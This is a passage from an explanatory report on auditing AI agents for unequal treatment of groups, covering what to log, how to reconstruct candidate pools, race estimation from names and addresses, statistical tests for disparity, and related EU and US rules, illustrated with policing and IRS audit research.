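*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) has since used such data for speeding. It covers 222,838 Florida drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft. Their phones reported their location and speed every ten seconds, and the researchers matched this data to state records so that they could include speeding drivers whom the police did not cite. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to receive a citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed.

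### What the log should contain

An agent's developer can save the pool as the agent works, which a police department can't easily do. An auditor needs these fields:

| Field | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The pool as the agent saw it | To count how many people from each group the agent could have chosen |
| The order of the pool | To separate a preference for a group from a preference for the top of the list |
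| The search query and any filters | To check for terms that favour a group, and to run the search again |
| People the agent considered and dropped, and at which step | To find the stage at which a group loses out |
| The attributes visible for each person at the time | To know what the agent could have reacted to |
| Blocked or altered attempts | To know what the agent tried to do before another part of the system stopped it |

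The order in which an agent sees people matters because agents may favour whatever comes first, as Allouah and colleagues' shopping agents favoured the top row of the page. If a jobs site lists people from one group lower down, an agent could contact fewer of them without knowing anyone's group.

The log should store a copy of the visible attributes, because profiles change. If a nurse adds her licence to her profile a week after the agent rejects her, an auditor who later looks at the profile will think the agent ignored a qualified person. The copy should also separate what the agent saw in the list of results from what it saw after opening a profile. An agent that rejected someone without opening her profile can't have reacted to a photograph that appears only there.

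The log should record blocked attempts as well as final actions. In Lee's rationed condition, a log of final actions would show a neutral response wherever the simulation had overridden an attempt to cooperate. Commercial agents face similar limits. If a recruiting agent may send only 100 messages a day and works through group A first, the limit will mostly block its messages to group B. The auditor needs the blocked messages to see that the agent chose people from both groups and that the order of sending caused the gap in messages sent.

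An agent's output may not mention the people it dropped. A model that receives 50 profiles and returns five names may not have made 45 separate rejections. It is safer to count everyone in the input as part of the pool and to treat any stated reasons for dropping people as extra evidence.

The pool can also shrink when one agent hands work to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends an auditable chain from the source data through retrieval and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. To show who was passed over, the retrieval and handoff entries would have to list everyone the agent received, as well as those it sent to the next step.

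A company may not want to keep personal data about people it never contacted. It could delete the profiles and keep only the number of people from each group in each pool. For the flagging agent, the two totals of 1,000 are enough to calculate the rates of 6% and 9%. But the company should count serious and minor cases separately, or an auditor couldn't tell whether the rates differ because group B had more serious cases. An auditor also can't use totals to check a factor that nobody thought to count.

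### When the agent builds its own pool

In the cases so far, the agent was given a list of people, but many agents build their own. A recruiting agent might search for "staff nurse", read the first page of results, change the query, open some profiles and stop when it has enough names. Its early choices limit its later ones, so even a log of every search result covers only the people left after an earlier selection, as police records do.

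Suppose a database contains 800 suitable people from each group. The agent's searches return 400 people from group A and 200 from group B. The agent opens the first 100 profiles, of which 80 belong to A and 20 to B, and writes to half of each group. The result depends on which pool the auditor uses:

| Pool | Group A contacted | Group B contacted | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles the agent opened | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1.0 |
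| People the searches returned | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.5 |
| Suitable people in the database | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) | 0.25 |

All three ratios are correct. Gaebler and colleagues make the same point about policing, where a study could start when an officer stops a driver, when the officer spots the driver, or when the police decide which neighbourhood to patrol. They argue that there is no statistical reason to prefer one starting point, and that a study measures discrimination across a different part of the process depending on where it starts.

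For the recruiting agent, the drop from 1.0 to 0.5 comes from the order of the results and the agent's decision to stop after 100 profiles. The drop from 0.5 to 0.25 comes from the wording of the queries and how the search engine matched them to profiles. The company that runs the database may be responsible for some of these causes, so an auditor who wants to assign responsibility should calculate all three ratios. That requires a log of every query, every result in order, and how far down each list the agent read. The ratio in the bottom row also requires information about people who don't appear in the log.

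### Estimating a missing pool

If nobody saved the pool, an auditor can try rerunning the agent's searches. The results will have changed somewhat, because people join, leave and edit their profiles, and some search tools tailor results to the user. The auditor can check how many of the people the agent contacted appear in the new results. The rebuilt pool is probably close to the original if 190 out of 200 appear, but not if only 90 do.

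The auditor can also reword the agent's queries. If a search for "registered nurse" returns many suitable people from group B who were missing from the results for "staff nurse", the agent's choice of words contributed to the gap. Without the original queries, the auditor has to run the whole agent again, perhaps many times, because it may search differently on each run.

In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) compared officers to estimate the racial mix of the people whom police in Chicago and Seattle could have arrested. Officers on the same assignment should encounter the same potential arrestees, but some make more arrests than others. The researchers assumed that the most active officers would arrest anyone whom another officer would arrest, and used the racial mix of those officers' arrests as their estimate.

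Black civilians made up 56% of arrestees but about 49% of the estimated pool. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black civilians, and the rate for Black civilians was 0.55 percentage points higher. The correction doubled that gap to 1.1 points. The calculation is equivalent to Knox and colleagues' formula with a ρ of about 0.24, since 0.55 + 0.24 × 2.3 is about 1.1.

An auditor could do something similar by giving the same cases to several versions of an agent and using the version that flags the most people. But the auditor still couldn't find anyone whom every version misses, and versions built on the same model may well miss the same people.

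Another substitute is an outside benchmark, such as a register of licensed nurses or a census. Fair-lending examiners do something similar when they compare a lender with its peers. Zhao and colleagues showed that an auditor who works with ratios needs only the mix of groups in the pool, and not its size:

true ratio = ratio in the log × (odds of group B in the log ÷ odds of group B in the pool)

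The odds of group B are the number of people in B divided by the number in A. In the flagging example, the escalation ratio in the log is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. The odds are 500 / 200 = 2.5 in the log and 1 in the pool, so the true ratio is 0.6 × 2.5 / 1 = 1.5.

The measured disparity depends heavily on the benchmark. In New York's stop records, Black civilians were 1.29 times as likely as white civilians to experience force once stopped. When Zhao and colleagues corrected this figure, the ratio rose to 13.6 with a population survey of the New York metropolitan area and to 32.3 with a national survey about contact with the police. Neither survey measured whom officers saw. The census counted 25 residents in the precinct that covers Central Park, so residents are a poor benchmark for the crowds that officers encounter there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their data lacked some relevant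 features of the encounters, which may have inflated the estimates, but they think this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of population benchmarks because the police often stop people who live elsewhere.

An auditor can reduce this dependence by calculating how wrong the benchmark would have to be for the true ratio to be 1. For the flagging agent, group B would have to make up 60% of the customers reviewed (odds of 1.5). The bank can probably say whether that is plausible.

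A natural experiment may remove the need for a benchmark. The best-known example in policing is the veil-of-darkness test, which Grogger and Ridgeway published in 2006. It assumes that officers can't easily see a driver's race at night. Researchers usually study hours that are light in summer and dark in winter, so that they compare people driving at the same time of day. If officers use race in deciding whom to stop, minority drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight.

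Suppose group B accounts for 500 of 1,000 stops in daylight and 400 of 1,000 after dark. The odds that a stopped driver is from group B are 1.0 in daylight and 0.67 after dark, a ratio of 1.5. Zhao and colleagues note that this ratio can substitute for the correction in their formula if the racial mix of drivers is the same by day and by night. Street lighting weakens the test because officers can still see some drivers after dark. The test also can't detect bias based on things visible at night, such as the type of car, or bias in which roads officers patrol.

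Software faults can create similar conditions for an agent. Suppose a fault stops a jobs site from sending names and photographs to a recruiting agent for two weeks, and group B's share of the people contacted rises from 30% to 45%. If the candidates and jobs were otherwise similar, the names or photographs were probably affecting the agent's choices. The comparison would miss bias based on other clues, like the word "actress" in the biographies that Gharat and colleagues used.

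### What tracing tools and laws require

Developers use tracing tools to record the steps an agent takes. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for these tools, includes conventions for AI models and agents. In late 2025, these covered details such as the model's name, the tools it called and the amount of text it processed. The recommended default was to leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, because these can be large and sensitive. A trace with those settings would show that an agent ran a search and sent some messages, but not which people the search returned. To record that, the operator would have to turn on fuller recording before the agent started work.

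The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, specifically including those that place targeted job advertisements, so the Act can apply before anyone has submitted an application. But it describes the purposes of the logs in general terms, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, and doesn't explicitly require a record of the candidate pool.

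The Act is more specific about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people remotely. Their logs must name the database that the system searched and include the input data that led to a match. The Act doesn't require logs to include inputs that led to no match, so a log that met only this minimum would have the same gap as police stop records.

Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Companies need to confirm which date now applies.

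New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before they use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. The audit must be less than a year old and compare selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), official guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, says that auditors may not use software to infer applicants' demographic characteristics. It also says that the law doesn't require employers to take any particular action in response to the results.

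The same guidance excludes most of what a recruiting agent does. Under that guidance, the law does not apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a résumé bank, contact potential candidates or invite applications, because a "candidate" is someone who has already applied for a specific position. Suppose an agent invites 140 people from group A and 60 from group B, chosen from pools of equal size, and half of those invited from each group apply. If a screening tool then accepts 20% of the 70 applicants from A and 20% of the 30 from B, the audit will report a ratio of 1.0 between the acceptance rates. The audit will not cover the agent's invitations, which caused the whole gap between the 14 people accepted from A and the six from B.

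## How can an auditor tell which group a recipient belongs to?

A log that lists everyone the agent could have chosen may not include their race, sex or religion. An auditor can ask people directly or match them to a record that lists their group, such as a voter register. If neither is possible, auditors usually estimate the group from a name and an address. They can also search the log for the group the agent assumed each person belonged to, though that assumption may be wrong.

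### Estimating race from a name and an address

The best-known American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the racial mix of people with a given surname and the share of each racial group that lives in a given place, both from census data:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The auditor calculates the product for each group, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

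Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname belong to the first and 60% to the second. A recipient with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.03% of the first group and 0.01% of the second. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for the first and 0.60 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for the second. The first product is two-thirds of the total, so the recipient has a 0.67 probability of belonging to the first group, even though the second was more likely based on surname alone.

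The method assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each group, which isn't quite true because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. It also relies on census data for the whole population, which an agent's candidate pool may not resemble. If everyone in the pool belongs to a profession that people in the first group are half as likely to enter, the odds fall from 2:1 to 1:1, and the correct probability is 0.50 instead of 0.67. An auditor who knows the true groups of a sample of people from the pool can check for this by seeing whether about two-thirds of those with a probability of 0.67 belong to the first group.

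American regulators have used BISG to check lenders that are not allowed to ask applicants their race. According to Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, BISG supported a $98 million fine against a large car-loan company. The case was controversial, partly because other researchers had found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps. Chen and colleagues showed that the error depends on how the auditor uses BISG's probabilities.

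### Cut-offs, weights and bounds

The simplest approach is to assign a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and to leave out anyone who doesn't pass it for either group. Chen and colleagues give an example in which this overstates the gap between groups. One neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a second has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood, which is richer, and no one in the second, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who estimates group from neighbourhood with a cut-off of 0.5 would assign everyone in the first to A and everyone in the second to B, and so measure a gap of 100 points.

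The alternative is to count each person partly in both groups. Someone in the first neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. This weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points here, but only because the lender treated everyone within a neighbourhood alike.

Suppose an agent contacts 30% of group A and 10% of group B in both neighbourhoods, a true gap of 20 percentage points. It therefore contacts 24% of people in the first neighbourhood and 16% in the second. The weighted estimate of the gap is only 3.2 points, because the weights don't reflect which people the agent chose within each neighbourhood.

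*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) added a second estimate from a regression, which fits a straight line to the relationship between people's estimated probability of belonging to a group and their outcome. In this example, the contact rate rises by 8 points as the probability of belonging to A rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Extending the line to cover 0 to 1 gives a difference of 20 points between the groups, which is correct. Regression works here because the agent treats everyone in a group alike, wherever they live.

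The table compares the three estimates for four invented agents in the same two neighbourhoods. Contact rates list A first, then B, and gaps are in percentage points.

| How the agent chooses | Contact rates, first neighbourhood | Contact rates, second neighbourhood | True gap | Cut-off | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By neighbourhood | 40% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 12 | 30 | 12 | 75 |
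| By group | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 | 20 |
| By both, favouring A | 40% / 20% | 30% / 10% | 24 | 18 | 7.2 | 45 |
| By both, favouring B among neighbours | 40% / 50% | 10% / 20% | 2 | 26 | 10.4 | 65 |

For the third agent, the true gap lies between the weighted and regression estimates. Elzayn and colleagues proved that this happens under two conditions. First, among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to A, members of A must do at least as well as members of B. Second, within each group, people with a higher estimated probability must do at least as well as people with a lower one. The result also holds if both patterns are reversed. The fourth agent breaks the first condition, and both estimates are too high.

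Better information about group membership narrows the range. In this set-up, the weighted estimate is 16% of the regression estimate. If the neighbourhoods were split 95 to 5 instead of 70 to 30, it would be 81%.

Chen and colleagues tested cut-offs and weighting on about 17 million mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. They estimated race from location alone. Cut-offs overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Lower cut-offs gave smaller errors, but only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

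Weighting could work better for AI agents. Chen and colleagues point out that it gives the right answer if an algorithm makes the decision and the auditor estimates group membership from all of the algorithm's inputs. A log of all the agent's inputs would make this possible in principle, though the auditor would need data on many people whose group is known to make accurate estimates from whole profiles. An auditor who used only names and addresses could badly understate the gap if the agent was reacting to photographs.

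Other recent methods account for more of the uncertainty. In 2021, Kallus, Mao and Zhou published bounds that cover every possibility consistent with the data and don't require the two conditions above. But when Elzayn and colleagues tried these bounds on tax data, the range was too wide to show which group had the higher rate. Elzayn and colleagues also used a "dual bootstrap", a resampling method that includes uncertainty about the race probabilities in the margin of error, and it made their results only slightly less precise.

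### Who gets a tax audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, conducts most of its audits by letter, asking taxpayers to prove something they claimed. The letters can look fair even when some groups receive far more of them. Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected about 780,000 for audit. The IRS doesn't collect taxpayers' race or use it to select returns.

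The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black with a version of BISG that adds first names. To check their method, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that list race. The estimated probabilities were reasonably accurate, and both conditions for the bounds held. Among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black were audited more often, and Black taxpayers were audited more often than others with the same estimated probability.

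The IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others according to the weighted estimate, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. Based on these estimates, Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. The researchers found similar gaps for four other years between 2010 and 2018.

In the researchers' main breakdown, about 70% of the gap in audit rates came from differences among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Black claimants also had higher audit rates than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most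 taxpayers.

To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which showed what the IRS would find if it audited people it normally doesn't. They simulated different ways to select EITC claimants for audit while keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%. The table gives the weighted estimates.

| How to choose claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
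|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The choice of target reversed the gap. The main IRS system for selecting EITC claimants looks for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. These claims often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, an error Black claimants made more often (27% compared with 16%). The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because someone living with an unmarried partner can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest underpayments usually came from people who hid business income, most of whom were not Black.

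Prediction errors probably added to the gap, which was larger when the simulation used predicted overclaims than when it used actual ones. One possible cause is that birth records, which the IRS uses to check family relationships, more often lacked the father's identity for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

Switching to auditing the largest predicted underpayments would make EITC audits nearly ten times as expensive overall, although the researchers estimated that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The researchers' simulations can't reproduce the IRS's confidential selection process exactly, but they are good evidence that a system can produce a large racial gap without any information about race.

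In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to a senator that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might be audited at higher rates. He said the IRS would use estimated race only to study past audits and never to choose whom to audit. In September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised to substantially reduce EITC audits conducted by letter, changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and began testing two other ways to select claimants for audit.

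*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), identified another possible source of bias. When taxpayers don't answer an audit letter, the IRS usually disallows the claim and counts the audit as a success. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Since the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it could end up targeting people who don't answer letters instead of people who broke the rules. GAO made six recommendations, including that the IRS exclude audits with no response when it calculates its success rate. The IRS agreed to all six, but GAO's latest updates, from January 2025, still listed them as open.

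The IRS cut EITC audits significantly in fiscal year 2024. But the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the agency had no results yet from its efforts and had set no goals for measuring whether the racial gap had shrunk. Fewer audits would affect fewer Black claimants, but the ratio between the groups could stay the same.

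### The group the agent perceives

The tax study measured gaps between the groups people actually belong to. A language model, however, can guess someone's group from a name, dialect or postcode and act on the guess. Its disparate treatment then depends on the perceived group, so some of the people it harms belong to a different one.

In a textbook exercise, Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an agent that services loans in India and can propose adverse actions, such as freezing an account. The lender has no record of customers' gender, but the agent infers it from their names. For the exercise, they generated a log of 6,000 accounts and deliberately made the agent harsher towards people it took to be women. The auditor must find this bias using the gender stated in the agent's written reasoning.

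The agent proposed adverse action for 36.9% of the accounts it took to be women's and 31.2% of those it took to be men's. This alone doesn't show bias, because the two groups might differ in risk. The auditor therefore sorted the accounts into ten bands by risk score and compared the two groups within each band. The gap within bands averaged 6.0 percentage points. A logistic regression, which estimates the effect of perceived gender while holding risk constant, gave a coefficient of 0.36, close to the 0.35 that the authors had built in.

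The gap would be smaller if the auditor used true gender instead. The agent's guesses were 85% accurate. If they were equally accurate for women and men, the agent would take 85% of women and 15% of men to be women. The gap at equal risk between actual women and men would then be 70% of the 6.0-point gap, or 4.2 points. If the guesses were 60% accurate, it would be 1.2 points, even though the agent was just as biased against anyone it took to be a woman.

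Comparing outcomes by true group also hides the people whose group the agent misjudged. Darapaneni and colleagues report that the agent misjudged the gender of 902 customers and proposed adverse action against 314 of them. Their code labels these 314 as harmed by the wrong inference, but most would probably have had the same outcome if judged correctly, since the agent proposed adverse action against about a third of all customers. If half of the 902 were men it took to be women, a 6-point bias against women would account for only about 27 of the adverse actions. The women it took to be men would have fared slightly better than if it had judged them correctly.

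An auditor should therefore measure both gaps where possible, because the gap by perceived group is better evidence of how the agent chooses, and the gap by true group shows how the harm falls on real populations.

The perceived group is easy to find in the exercise because the agent writes it down, which real agents may not do. Even when Lee's agents could see group labels, they named a group in less than a third of their stated reasons. An auditor could ask the same model to guess each person's group from the same profiles, but that would show what the model can infer, not what influenced its choice. Names can also suggest traits other than race or sex, such as social class.

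### What the law allows

The rules on collecting group data vary by country and by industry. American mortgage data include applicants' race, but lenders generally can't require it for credit cards or car loans. They can ask applicants to volunteer it for compliance checks, as long as the answer doesn't affect the decision. New York City's hiring audits can't use BISG because the city's rules prohibit inferring demographics with software.

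European data protection law specially restricts the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and some other characteristics. Sex and age are not among these, so companies can test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary rules for personal data. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only the companies that develop high-risk systems, called providers, to use the restricted data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. An employer that buys a recruiting agent can now rely on this permission too.

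The permission is for exceptional cases where using the data is strictly necessary, and it has six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
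- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Read literally, the fourth condition would stop a company from giving an outside auditor a log with customers' ethnicity attached, though the company could run the auditor's tests itself and share only the totals. It is also unclear how the first condition applies to a method like BISG. A company might have to show that estimates from names are too inaccurate before it collects people's actual ethnicity, but an estimate of someone's ethnicity may itself count as restricted data.

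The new permission doesn't require anyone to test for bias. The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, but the 2026 regulation postponed the obligations for such systems.

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an agent's own guesses may also be unlawful. Under India's data protection law, a company can generally use personal data only for a stated purpose, and a customer who provides a name to get a loan hasn't agreed to let an agent infer her gender from it. No court has tested this argument. They recommend that companies remove the information that makes such guesses possible, or instruct the agent not to make them. Removing the information is safer for an audit, because an agent that is only told not to guess might stop writing its guesses down but still act on them, and the auditor would lose the evidence.

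## Which statistical tests reveal unequal targeting in a log?

An auditor who knows or has estimated each recipient's group can look for a targeting gap, a difference between groups in the chance that the agent selects someone or gives them a particular action. It is hard to tell an unfair gap from one caused by chance or by real differences in what people needed. The simplest test requires only a list of actions and recipients, while the most demanding ones require a record of everyone the agent could have chosen each time.

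### Counting actions by group

The auditor starts with a table that has a row for each group and a column for each type of action. To compare two groups on one action, such as an invitation, the usual test is:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

n_A and n_B are the sizes of the two groups, p_A and p_B are the shares of each group who got the action, and p is the share for both groups combined. If the agent treats the groups alike, z will lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

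Lee's simulation provides a real example. When Lee rationed cooperation, agents running on Gemma gave compliments in 76.0% of 4,678 turns with their own group and 64.7% of 5,322 turns with the other group. The share for all 10,000 turns was 70.0%, so:

z = (0.760 − 0.647) / √[0.70 × 0.30 × (1/4,678 + 1/5,322)] = 0.113 / 0.0092 = 12.3

If turns were independent, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. The gap isn't visible in the action totals, which are about 70% compliments and 30% neutral responses.

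A chi-square test covers all the action types at once. For each cell of the table, the auditor works out the count to expect if group made no difference, then adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With two groups and two outcomes, χ² equals z squared, which is about 151 for Gemma's compliments. For a larger table, it shows that treatment differs between the groups but not which action accounts for the difference.

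Both tests leave out anyone the agent did not act on, unless the log includes the candidate pool and the auditor adds a column for "no action". Neither test adjusts for what each recipient needed or deserved.

### Comparing people with similar needs

Suppose a housing charity's agent decides which applicants to phone, and group B has more urgent cases.

| | Group A phoned | Group B phoned |
|---|---|---|
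| Urgent cases | 80 of 100 (80%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Routine cases | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| All cases | 160 of 500 (32%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |

The overall rates are identical, so z is 0, but the agent favours group A among both urgent and routine cases. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test, which statisticians developed in the 1950s, finds gaps like this by comparing people within bands of similar need or merit and then combining the results:

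CMH = [Σ (a_k − E_k)]² / Σ V_k

E_k = n_Ak m_k / N_k

V_k = n_Ak n_Bk m_k (N_k − m_k) / [N_k² (N_k − 1)]

Band k contains N_k people, of whom n_Ak are in group A and n_Bk are in group B. The agent phones m_k of them, including a_k from group A. If the agent ignored group membership, the number it phoned from group A would have mean E_k and variance V_k.

The agent phoned 230 of the 400 urgent cases, so E for group A's 100 urgent cases is 57.5, but the agent phoned 80 of them. For group A's routine cases, E is 60 and the agent again phoned 80. The total excess is 42.5 and the variances add up to 35.4, so the CMH statistic is 42.5² / 35.4, or about 51. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

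This test is based on conditional statistical parity, the term *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses for equal rates among people who are alike on legitimate factors. The auditor has to decide which factors are legitimate, and leaving out an important one can create or hide a gap.

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel (CMH) test can also miss a gap that changes direction. If the agent favoured group A in urgent cases and group B in routine ones, the two gaps could cancel out, so the auditor should check each band of similar cases as well as the total. Narrower bands make the comparison fairer but leave more data unused, because a band adds nothing to the test if it has people from only one group or if everyone in it got the same treatment.

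### Modelling each choice

If the log contains the pool for each choice, the auditor can estimate how much a candidate's group affected the agent's decision. The conditional logit model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to shopping agents can do this with an extra term for group:

P(i) = exp(βx_i + γg_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γg_j)

P(i) is the probability that the agent picks candidate i, and the sum runs over everyone in the pool. The x terms are relevant facts such as experience, β is the weight the agent gives them, and g is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. γ is the targeting effect. If it is 0.5, a candidate from group A has e^0.5, or 1.65, times the odds of an otherwise identical candidate from group B. In a pool of ten such candidates, five from each group, each member of A has a 12.4% chance and each member of B has a 7.6% chance. If the agents also belong to groups, as Lee's do, g can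 instead be 1 for candidates who share the choosing agent's group.

Software finds the values of β and γ that make the logged choices most likely. Because the model compares candidates only with others in the same pool, anything they share, such as the job or the date, cancels out. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), a study of how language models choose software tools, varied one feature of the tools at a time and kept three others the same for every candidate. The statistical model therefore needed terms only for the varied feature and for position in the list.

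An option's position on the page can strongly affect whether an agent picks it. Allouah and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 would pick the same product 37% of the time at the top left of the page and 4% of the time at the bottom right. An auditor who leaves position out of the statistical model could mistake a position effect for a preference for one group.

*Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) used this kind of model to study whom agents choose to connect with. In one experiment, agents stood in for 769 members of a Facebook network at Caltech and chose from lists of 15 people. The researchers estimated how a candidate's popularity, the number of shared friends and the similarity of the two profiles affected these choices. Similarity had a positive effect for all five language models, with coefficients from 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.43 for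 Llama 3.

In a company network where everyone was either a manager or a subordinate, the coefficient for similarity was negative for all five. The researchers attribute this to subordinates wanting connections with managers to advance their careers. A large coefficient therefore shows that an attribute affected the choice, but the auditor has to find out why.

The estimate also depends on using the right pool. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) simulated 1,000 people who each considered only 10 of 100 options. When the analysis assumed they had considered all 100, the estimates could be badly biased. An auditor risks the same error by treating everyone in a database as the pool when the agent read only the first page of results.

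The model assumes that removing one candidate doesn't change the relative odds of the others, which would be wrong for an agent trying to build a balanced team. If the agent never picks anyone from group B, no finite value of γ fits the log.

### Shuffling groups within each pool

A permutation test still works when the agent never picks anyone from group B. The auditor counts how many people the agent selected from each group, then randomly reassigns the group labels within each pool, leaving the agent's selections as they were, and counts again. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is:

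p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Suppose a pool has three people from group A and three from group B, and the agent selects only the three from group A. There are 20 ways to assign three A labels to six people, and only one gives this result, so its probability is 1 in 20 if the labels are unrelated to selection. If the same thing happens in a second pool, the combined probability is 1 in 400. The calculation is valid even for very small pools.

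*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) proves that the p-value is valid for sets of profiles that are identical except for a name signalling race and gender. People in a real pool differ in other ways. If group A is better qualified on average, a fair agent will select more people from it, and the test will show a significant gap. The auditor can reduce this problem by shuffling labels only among similarly qualified people in the same pool, though that leaves fewer people to compare.

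A test that shuffles labels also needs a measure that shuffling can change. Morla and colleagues point out that the difference between the highest and lowest score in a set stays the same when the labels are shuffled, so testing it would always give a p-value of 1. They instead compared the groups' average scores across all the sets.

### Why the Gemma result is less certain than it looks

The calculation behind the z of 12.3 treats Gemma's 10,000 turns as independent, but they came from 20 runs, and earlier turns in a run could affect later ones. For example, two agents that happened to get on well early in a run might keep complimenting each other, so their later turns would add less evidence than independent turns would.

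The auditor can allow for this by treating each run as a single observation. Lee reports how much more an average turn raised trust within groups than between them. For Gemma, the average over 20 runs was 0.017, with a standard deviation of 0.009. This is almost the same measure as the compliment gap, because a compliment raised trust by 0.15 and Gemma did little else that affected trust (0.113 × 0.15 = 0.017). The run-level test is:

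t = 0.017 / (0.009 / √20) = 8.4

The published figures are rounded, so the exact adjusted z could be anywhere from about 8 to 9. Comparing it with the unadjusted z of 12.3 suggests that the 10,000 turns carried about as much information as 4,700 independent ones. The gap is still far too large to be chance, but the same adjustment would reduce a z of 2.5 to 1.7, which is not significant.

Lee's test of whether Gemma's overall mix of actions changed when labels became visible may not be significant either. That test also pooled the turns, and its chi-square was 10, just above the threshold of 9.5. If dependence inflated this value as much as the compliment result, the correct value would be about 5. Lee's main tests of bias avoid the problem because they compare whole runs.

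An auditor with the full logs could resample the runs by drawing 20 at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, recalculating the gap, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a margin of error. Judging by the variation between runs, Gemma's compliment gap would range from about 8.5 to 14 percentage points, compared with 9.5 to 13 if the turns were independent. The auditor could also shuffle the group labels among the 20 agents in each run while leaving every action in place, which preserves the dependence between turns.

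In a company's log, a "run" should include all the work that shares a memory, such as everything done for one job opening. If an agent has one continuous memory, its entire log is a single run, and the auditor would have to compare it with other deployments or restart the agent several times with a fresh memory.

### How large the log has to be

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of records an auditor needs. For two groups of equal size, it becomes:

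n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / gap²

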